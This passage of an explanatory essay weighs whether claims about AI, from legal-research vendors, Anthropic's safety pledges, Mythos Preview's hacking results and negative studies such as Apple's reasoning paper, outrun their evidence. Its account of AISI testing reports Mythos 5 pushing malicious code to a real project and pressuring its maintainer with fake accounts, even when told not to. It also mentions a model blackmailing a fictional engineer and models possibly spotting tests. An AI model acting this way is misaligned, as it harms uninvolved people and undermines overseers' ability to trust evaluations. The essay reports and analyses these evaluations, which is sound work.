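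Both companies disputed the results, and their replies had some merit. Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested Practical Law, which is not its main tool for researching cases. The researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool but didn't get it until later, and it then did worse than Practical Law. Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests, based on how customers use the product, showed about 90% accuracy. That figure is compatible with the 33%, because the Stanford team deliberately included questions likely to cause errors, but neither figure supports a claim that the tool avoids hallucinations.

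LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that linked citations would be free of hallucination, not that every answer would be perfect. That is literally correct, because the advertisement says that the linked case exists, and a real case can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. But a lawyer who reads "100% hallucination-free" is likely to assume that the answer is reliable too. LexisNexis probably sold the product on this implied claim, to use Li's term, though its reply defended the literal one.

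Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, has compared vendors' past and current online marketing. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), he found that the main vendors had been somewhat more cautious than others, but that most still overclaimed and eventually backtracked, "at least implicitly". His comparison leaves out what salespeople told law firms, and it doesn't establish why the wording changed. The Stanford study, the court cases, competition and the threat of penalties for false accuracy claims could all have contributed. When a vendor backtracks without announcing it, earlier customers are left with their original impression, even though new ones are better informed.

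### "Not a safe AI company"

Some safety claims cover a whole company rather than one product. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its signatories include Nobel laureates, Fields medallists, AI safety researchers and people who want AI development to go faster. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 of them within a week. The statement in effect accuses Anthropic of safetywashing, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, also co-wrote the safetywashing study.

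Parts of the statement are testable, and others are judgements:

| Wording | Kind of claim | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic "races to build" self-improving AI "first" | Partly testable | Its research plans and what it tells investors; "races" also implies a motive |
| It "uses safety branding" | Testable | Its president, Daniela Amodei, stressed a "safety-first" culture on the day of the listing |
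| It "weakened its safety pledges" | Testable | Successive versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| It did so "quietly" | Testable | How it announced the changes |
| It lobbied for "self-serving regulation" | Lobbying is testable, "self-serving" is a judgement | Lobbying records |
| It "is not a safe AI company" | Judgement | No agreed test |

The charge about pledges is largely accurate. From 2023, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". On 24 February 2026 it removed that language. It also moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing its models, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. These changes weakened Anthropic's promises about future models, but Williams and Freund stress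 that it did not lower any protections already in place.

"Quietly" is a poor description of the February change. Anthropic published the new policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained it to *TIME*, and Holden Karnofsky, who had led the rewrite, wrote a long post about it. Anthropic also posts marked-up copies showing what changed between versions. The word describes an earlier change somewhat better. In 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of dropping a promise to define its next level of protections in time. Its author later added a correction because a marked-up copy linked from Anthropic's version history did discuss the change, although the page itself did not highlight it.

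The old pause commitment was also weaker than it sounded. A footnote in the original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Karnofsky acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Like Apple with "Available Now", Anthropic had stated the main claim prominently and put the exception in small print. On that view, the overclaim dates from 2023, and Anthropic partly corrected it in 2026.

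Anthropic had promised acceptable risk, but reporters then made the abandoned promise sound even stronger, like a guarantee of safety that nobody could have given. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described a rule under which the company would stop training "unless it could be certain that AI would be safe". Futurism wrote that Anthropic would stop if it "couldn't guarantee" proper guardrails.

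The MisAnthropic Statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company", but there is no comparable text to check that phrase against. The signatories don't define a safe AI company and probably wouldn't agree on a definition. Some fear that people will lose control of self-improving AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, instead argues in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that chatbots do now. The statement doesn't rank Anthropic below its competitors, since its introduction says that they are racing too. Max Tegmark, who signed it, chairs the Future of Life Institute, which gave failing grades to three other companies in its July index but not to Anthropic. The statement and those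 grades are consistent if every company in the race falls short. The headline of Constantin (2026), *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, kept the statement's wording, but the title at the top of the article shortened it to "unsafe".

Anthropic's defence has been just as general. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, an article on the company's split with the safety movement, Nolan (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company was trying to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. This doesn't answer the charge about pledges. Kaplan had been more specific in February, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors continued. People can reasonably disagree about this forecast of what rivals would do. Williams and Freund found it mostly convincing, though they argued that a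 company with this view ought to campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone.

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The same day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagreed with the first claim and argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Outsiders can observe the pause, but the promise to stop is much harder to hold Anthropic to than the one it dropped in February,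 because it depends on what the company's leaders believe and sets no threshold that anyone else could check.

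## Do warnings that a model is dangerous outrun their evidence?

When a company warns the public that its model could break into computers, it also tells customers that the model is very good with computers. Readers can't tell from the wording whether caution or publicity mattered more to the company. Either way, the warning is a capability claim and needs evidence like any other.

Some warnings need more than one kind of evidence. A warning that a model can write a working attack requires evidence of what the model is able to do. If the warning is that the model attacks people unprompted, testers have to observe that tendency separately, as they did in the 2025 scenario where Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer. A warning that the public must not have the model also depends on a forecast of what people would do with it.

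In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version because it feared malicious uses such as mass-produced fake news. Its evidence was mostly samples of text, which showed that the model was fluent but not that anyone would use it to do harm. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, so its warning was closer to an acknowledged guess, but headlines left out that caveat and shortened the warning to "too dangerous to release". OpenAI then published larger versions in stages and released the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

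### Marketing or sincerity?

*Against Credulous AI Hype*, a 2026 essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that people should read everything a company publishes with a new model as advertising. Its main target is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. The essay suggests that the model may not have been ready and that Anthropic may have wanted to build excitement before selling shares. One commenter added that calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" had also been a marketing strategy.

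Another commenter replied that companies don't usually advertise a business product by calling it extremely dangerous, or publish mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to discover, and that Anthropic had done both. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, whom the essay criticises, thought withholding the model was costing Anthropic a lot of money. Its annualised revenue had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months, which makes the sacrifice look larger but also means the company could afford to wait.

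A piece of evidence $E$ helps to separate these explanations only if the ratio

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{sincere})}{P(E \mid \text{marketing})}$$

is far from 1. For a dramatic announcement it is probably close to 1, because a worried company and a self-promoting one would both make it. Acts that cost money or risk embarrassment are more informative. A company might turn away customers for longer than is convenient, or let outsiders run tests that could contradict it. Internal emails would be better still, but they seldom come out without a lawsuit.

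Anthropic did let outsiders test the model. It also published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document, for each secret flaw or attack it mentioned. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had the document in April. Until then, the hash proves nothing about the document's contents, as Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote. A company that had invented its findings would have been foolish to publish hashes, so this is some evidence that Anthropic was sincere. But sincere people also overclaim, and some claims in the April announcement had better evidence than others.

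### Claim one: the model finds serious flaws

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's technical case in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave the model a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions and wrote a report. A second copy of the model then judged whether the report was real and interesting. This process found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video library FFmpeg.

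The researchers reported that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but cautioned that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since they had paid almost $20,000 for about a thousand runs. They also acknowledged a larger problem, which was that developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic couldn't describe the rest and outsiders had to take most of the evidence on trust.

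Anthropic claimed to have found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Human contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from these to the other reports, and explicitly made the extrapolation conditional.

Critics pointed to a test by the security company AISLE, in which much smaller open models recognised many of the same flaws. As a commenter on the essay objected, AISLE had given those models selected pieces of code and did not report how often they raised false alarms. The commenter added that AISLE sells a product whose value depends on the software around a model mattering more than the model. Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. AISLE's defenders made a better argument than the test when they answered that the company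 had been finding real flaws with its own system for months.

Later figures support the claim that the flaws are real more strongly than the claim that they are severe. Anthropic's May update, quoted by longform.social, reported 6,202 apparently high or critical flaws in open-source projects. Of the 1,752 that outside firms had assessed, 90.6% were valid, but only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical, which is still consistent with the claim of "thousands".

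*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a September analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. Maintainers may have some reason to play down their own bugs, but they also know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

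Garrity counted 26,153 findings, of which 202 were marked fixed and 2,096 more, about ten times as many, had been reported to maintainers without a confirmed fix. The small number of fixes is weak evidence that the flaws aren't real, because people have to check each one and many maintainers are volunteers. But it does count against any suggestion that finding flaws quickly makes software safe quickly. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes where the ledger showed 202, an odd discrepancy in a document meant to let outsiders check the company's claims.

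### Claim two: it turns them into working attacks

Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, or working attacks, twice in several hundred attempts, and that Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mozilla had already fixed all the flaws in the next version of Firefox. The test used an imitation of one part of the browser, without the sandbox that normally stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Anthropic disclosed the fixes in the main text and the missing sandbox in a footnote.

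Wiblin described this as a 72% success rate at turning a Firefox bug into "an effective way to accomplish something really bad". That is a wider claim, since an attack that works only without the sandbox can't do much to someone using the real browser. *Against Credulous AI Hype* adds that nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, and that the rate fell to 4.4% when Anthropic removed them. Even 4.4% is higher than the roughly 1% that Opus 4.6 managed with those bugs included, so the model had clearly improved, though the size of the improvement depends heavily on the two bugs.

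The objection about old bugs applies to this experiment more than to the claim as a whole. In another test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third of five levels of severity. Ten in 7,000 is a much lower rate than 72%, but it is better evidence that the model can attack software people actually run.

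The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then ran its own trials. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. With so few attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

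Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI hadn't tested any hardened networks, so this is an underclaim, made in an article that was trying to report the model's limits.

Anthropic's own claims, by contrast, became stronger. By July it wrote that it had shown the model could find and exploit flaws in "almost every piece of software we pointed it at". But its April post had described a flaw in a virtual-machine program that the model could not turn into a working exploit, and a flaw in FFmpeg that would be hard for anyone to exploit. The evidence doesn't support "almost every", though it does support the claim that the model builds exploits far more often than earlier models, including some against fully patched software.

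### Claim three: it matches or beats experts

Carlini and colleagues wrote that findings like these were "previously only achievable by expert professionals". InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a sceptical column in *MIT Technology Review*, attributes to Anthropic the stronger claim that Mythos finds flaws better than most security experts.

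None of the April experiments had experts and the model search the same programs for the same length of time. The OpenBSD flaw is suggestive because people had missed it for 27 years, but nobody knows how many experts ever read those lines, or how many flaws the model missed that an expert would have caught. AISI also estimated, rather than measured, the 20 hours its simulated attack would take a person.

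Better evidence came on 28 July, though from a neighbouring field. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message). HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its underlying mathematical structure in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The person working with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave project management advice.

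For the small version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work from about $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), the published code should recover a key in under four hours on a large server. Larger keys remained impractical to break, though they would need to be twice as long to give the security the designers had promised.

Anthropic said clearly that nobody had deployed HAWK and that the attack didn't affect other candidates. The Hacker News also noted that no production system was at risk, but its article's web address contains the words "claude ai just cracked post quantum", which widens the claim from one scheme to a whole field. Anthropic's second result that day, a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, needs an impossible amount of data and has no practical use. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog,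 warned that the two results were "just very different in quality".

Anthropic concluded that Claude could do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". This seems fair for the HAWK attack, because top experts had looked at the same scheme and missed the symmetry. As a general statement about cryptography, it relies on the best results of a search that also produced several minor ones. The cryptography research also can't support the April claim of being "better than most experts at finding flaws", because it came three months later and concerns mathematics, not software flaws. That claim may well have been true in April, but Anthropic hadn't measured it.

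### Claim four: the public shouldn't have it

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group through Project Glasswing, a programme for fixing important software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic (2026) named eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building complete attacks was one of the main reasons for limiting the release. This is a better reason than its skill at finding flaws, because Opus 4.6, which Carlini and colleagues described as "extremely competent" at finding flaws, was already on sale.

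The case for restriction also assumes that delay helps defenders more than attackers, and the evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic said in its May progress report that Palo Alto Networks, a partner, had shipped over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release. Open-source maintainers were slower. Of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported to them by then, only 75 had patches, and some maintainers had asked for fewer reports, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. This backlog is a reason to keep a model that is very good at finding flaws away from attackers, but it also means the delay was helping defenders less than the partners' figures suggest.

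Nobody can know what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model openly. Caution was sensible in April, given the exploits and the unpatched software. Calling the restriction *necessary* would require evidence about what attackers could already do with other models, which Anthropic didn't provide. The restriction was also good publicity. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page model card for a product the public couldn't buy, which it had never done before.

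### What Mythos 5 did in July

All of those claims concern what a model can do when someone directs it. In late July a successor, Mythos 5, went beyond what it was asked to do when AISI gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

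AISI's *Incident Report* (4 August 2026) prominently states the test conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that the exercise had no solution within the rules, but it also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) also states in its opening paragraph that internet access was on and the safeguards were off. It reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. Those nine were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

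AISI added, correctly, that these conditions don't reflect how the public gets frontier models. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* pointed out that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited customers without the filters built into its public sibling, Fable 5, so some real users also have the model with safeguards off, as in the test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined for AISI whether the behaviour was just a product of a badly designed test. They restarted the model in a simulation from just before the attack, and edited its notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits the model still attacked every time, although when asked directly it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the notes also contained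 an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 trials.

They then put eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of trials, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, while the other four did so in 1% or fewer. Every model faced the same kind of scenario, so the set-up alone can't explain the differences. The low scores are harder to interpret because newer Claude models identified the scenarios as possible tests much more often, and AISI couldn't tell whether they behaved better or were just better at detecting tests. Astra usually described its surroundings as fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement came from better training.

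Good evidence therefore supports the warning that Mythos 5 will sometimes attack outsiders unprompted during a hard hacking task. Quoting the 60% as a rate for ordinary use would be an overclaim, because each scenario began with a record of failed attempts at a hacking challenge. AISI made no such claim and wrote in August that it couldn't yet say how likely the behaviour was in other settings.

### What the headlines kept

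Most headlines in August mentioned that this was a test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) did, and so did TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* (2026), though "rogue" suggests an escape and AISI had specified that no model broke out of its sandbox. Two October headlines left out the test. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) at least included the word "tried". Most people would take *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) to mean that harm occurred. None of the four headlines mentioned the internet access or the missing safeguards.

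The articles were more accurate than their headlines. Axios gave both conditions, and so did eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. The Record reported AISI's request for "caution and nuance", but it also wrote that the agent had "planted" malicious code, which sounds as if the attempt succeeded. eSecurity Planet reported that no attempt caused real-world harm, although AISI had written only that it had found no evidence of harm. AISI (2026) made the same change in its October summary, writing that "no real-world harm was caused". Two more months of investigation may have justified the firmer wording, but AISI doesn't give a reason for it in the summary's opening.

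Sometimes one article has two headlines with different scopes. The headline that search engines display for Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* mentions the tests, but the headline on the page, "AI agents went 'rogue' again—this time with a heap of deception", does not. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026), published in October, covers a different set of incidents, which Anthropic described as having "minimal real-world impact". The headline on the page ends with "during testing", but the social media title omits those words.

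## Can claims that AI fails be overclaims too?

Help Net Security wrote that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably attack hardened networks, but AISI hadn't tested it on any. Negative claims usually need more evidence than positive ones, because one success is enough to show that "AI can do X", while "AI cannot do X" covers every available system with every prompt, tool and budget. A failed test of one model shows only that this model failed in that set-up. The negative claim becomes reasonable when people who want a success have tried the best systems with good elicitation and still failed, or when there is a theoretical reason why no such system could succeed. Without either, it is an overclaim because it overstates the evidence, even though it understates what AI can do.

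### Old failures and new models

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned fellow language-processing researchers that, in resisting hype, many of them had made false claims that understated what AI systems could do. One example began in 2017, when Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered the passages in a reading test called SQuAD in ways that fooled the best systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder altered version. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69, which halved the errors on the altered version. But an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

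This happens partly because careful analysis takes time. Bowman sampled ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model newer than summer 2019. Five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model of similar design, DeBERTa, scored 96%. Developers also tend to rerun the tests that earlier models passed, while few people rerun the tests those models failed.

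To build an "adversarial" test set, people write questions and keep only the ones a chosen model gets wrong. That model scores zero by design, and similar models will also do badly. Bowman points out that people could build such a set against a careful human too, because many questions about language have no single right answer.

Even a valid impossibility argument has a limited scope. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, in the sense of how language relates to the world outside it. Bowman accepts this under some definitions of "meaning". But other researchers cited the argument as if it predicted how well a model will translate or summarise, which it doesn't.

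Bowman mainly worried that researchers would lose credibility. If a company can see that its system works, it has little reason to trust researchers who call the system useless, and it may ignore their accurate warnings that the system is biased. Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a model like it.

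### How far behind is the research?

Bowman's case rests on selected examples and small samples. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor measured the delay on a far larger scale. They searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. Of the 112,303 records they found, they kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task, such as diagnosis or legal reasoning, and reported a numerical result. They used a DeepSeek model to classify the papers, and two people labelled a sample to check the classifications.

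To compare models they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each paper they calculated

$$\text{gap} = \text{index of the best model publicly available at the time of testing} - \text{index of the best model tested}$$

The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It grew by about four points a year, while the best available models improved by about 12.5 points a year.

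A study of an old model can be accurate and useful if the paper identifies the model and doesn't generalise beyond it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class, and the odds of this rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Readers often can't narrow the claim themselves. Only 18.4% of the full texts that the researchers could process gave the date of the tests. For models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on.

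The figure of 10.45 depends on an assumption about when the models were tested. Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If they assume a full year, the median falls to 3.83, and if they assume no delay, it rises to 14.84. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model that the index covers, the median was 3.52. Those papers aren't a random sample, since 28% of medical papers give a date and only 5% of coding papers do. But 3.52 involves the least guesswork, and anyone who quotes 10.45 should also quote 3.52.

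The gap also doesn't measure error. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", and they didn't rerun any of the studies on newer models. They had predicted that papers with negative conclusions would use weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference (−0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20). *Frontier Lag* therefore provides no evidence that sceptics choose weak models. The delay probably still weakens negative conclusions more than positive ones, because a newer model will usually pass the tests an older model passed and may also pass some that the older model failed.

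The paper's subtitle refers to "Capability Misrepresentation", and a footnote explains that "misrepresentation" doesn't imply bad faith by individual researchers. Someone who sees only the title in a reference list will miss the footnote, just as buyers could miss Apple's small print about Siri.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI:

| Part | What authors would report |
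|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and access method, dates of testing |
| Context | The model's rank within its family and why they chose it, whether the claim concerns the best models or a particular tier, what they compared it with |
| Set-up | Reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, surrounding software, prompts |
| Interpretation | Sampling settings and number of runs, whether the conclusion matches the evidence |

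Gringras and Salahshoor would have journals reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the kind of capability claim or, where relevant, the reasoning mode. Reporting these would take about two sentences. The test date isn't among the three, even though missing dates are the largest source of uncertainty in the audit. A separate specification for the same checklist does require the date, and they haven't yet reconciled the two documents. They plan a second audit in 2028, which could show whether reporting has improved but not whether the checklist caused the improvement.

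### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver must move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. The researchers took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) per answer, and checked every move with a simulator.

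Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both solved none of the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models wrote out less reasoning, though most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help.

Shojaee and colleagues called this a "complete accuracy collapse" and suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *The Guardian* then applied the collapse to "advanced AI" and "complex problems" in its headline. The paper's limitations section is much narrower and describes the puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". The team mostly chose models whose working they could read, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Their only OpenAI model was o3-mini, although the stronger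 o3 had been available since April. Choosing models with readable working made sense for studying how models work through a puzzle, but it weakens any claim about the best systems.

Lawsen (2025) replied to the Apple paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. The most damaging objection is that the Apple team marked models wrong for not solving a version of the river-crossing puzzle that has no solution, with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. This was a real error, but it doesn't explain the whole result, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

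Lawsen also argues that the models reached their output limit or chose to stop. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, but most models failed before nine. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Several models wrote a correct program for the 15-disk puzzle when asked. There were too few trials to support firm statistical conclusions, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it is a different skill from carrying out 32,767 moves without an error.

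A formula in Lawsen's comment suggests another explanation for the sudden drop. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently, its chance of completing *T* steps is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^T$$

With 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, with eight disks (255 moves) 8% of the time and with ten disks (1,023 moves) almost never. On a chart this looks like a collapse, though its accuracy per move is the same at every size. But constant accuracy doesn't explain all of the Apple data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and went wrong before move 50 with twelve, so its accuracy per move can't have been the same for both.

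Later experiments supported some of these claims and weakened others. In July 2025, a group that included Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and Manuel Cebrian repeated two of the puzzles. Models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions. That November, researchers at Cognizant, an IT company, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no reasoning mode, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They had several fresh copies of the model work out each move and chose the move by a vote among them.

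The evidence from 2025 therefore supports the claim that the tested models made mistakes when they carried out a long procedure in one answer. It doesn't support the claim of a general barrier to reasoning, and the Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI's agents in September 2026 is strong evidence against one. Even in June 2025, four puzzles were too little evidence to justify the title "The Illusion of Thinking".

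### Ninety-five per cent of what?

The other negative claim came from Project NANDA, an MIT group that works on AI agents. Estrada (2025) reported its findings in *Fortune* on 18 August under the headline "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing".

The podcaster Rob Wiblin went back to the report in 2026 and found that the headline misdescribed it. Among the organisations surveyed, 60% had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into successful use. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did,

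$$\frac{5\%}{20\%} = 25\%$$

succeeded. To count as a success, a tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a project that broke even was a failure. Journalists didn't invent the mistake, since the report's authors had themselves described their results as a 95% failure rate.

The 95% figure then changed meaning from article to article. On 19 August, Fortune (2025) applied it to organisations that saw no effect on profit and loss from their formal AI investments. Two days later, Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) applied it to pilots that produced no discernible savings or profits. In September, BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) applied it to pilots that never reached production. These are different claims, because a pilot can reach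 production without raising profits.

The same report could have led to the opposite headline. Fortune also reported that workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of the companies had official subscriptions.

Few readers could check any of this, because the report was available only to people who filled in a form. The press reported 150 interviews and 350 survey responses, but Wiblin found 52 interviews and 153 survey responses in the report. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, called on the project to release its full data or retract the report, according to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025).

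Wiblin also points to the authors' interests. All four worked on AI agents, and they concluded that existing tools fail because they lack memory and learning, which agent systems, including NANDA's own, would supply. A company selling a new kind of AI can gain from claims that the old kind fails, although people usually suspect AI companies of exaggerating success. Fortune saw no indication that the group had skewed its results, and Wiblin thinks its members sincerely believe in their products.

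The rebuttal has weaknesses too. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin supposes, it represents about three companies, and the true share could be from about 1% to 16%. The 25% would then be roughly three successes among ten pilots, which is compatible with a success rate from 7% to 65%. Wiblin nevertheless calls the 25% "very impressive" and suggests a headline in which "almost all workers" at these companies use AI tools. The survey found that workers at almost all of the *companies* used them, and a firm of 1,000 people could count even if only a few used a chatbot.

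Other surveys don't settle the question. Fortune cites one from 2023 in which 88% of AI pilots failed to reach production and one from 2025 in which companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. Neither survey measured profit, and they didn't move the stock market as the 95% figure apparently did.

Sales are more recent but indirect evidence. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Customers probably wouldn't spend that much on tools that almost never helped them. But revenue includes ordinary chatbot subscriptions and doesn't show how many custom projects pay for themselves.

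### Why people can overclaim and still expect too little

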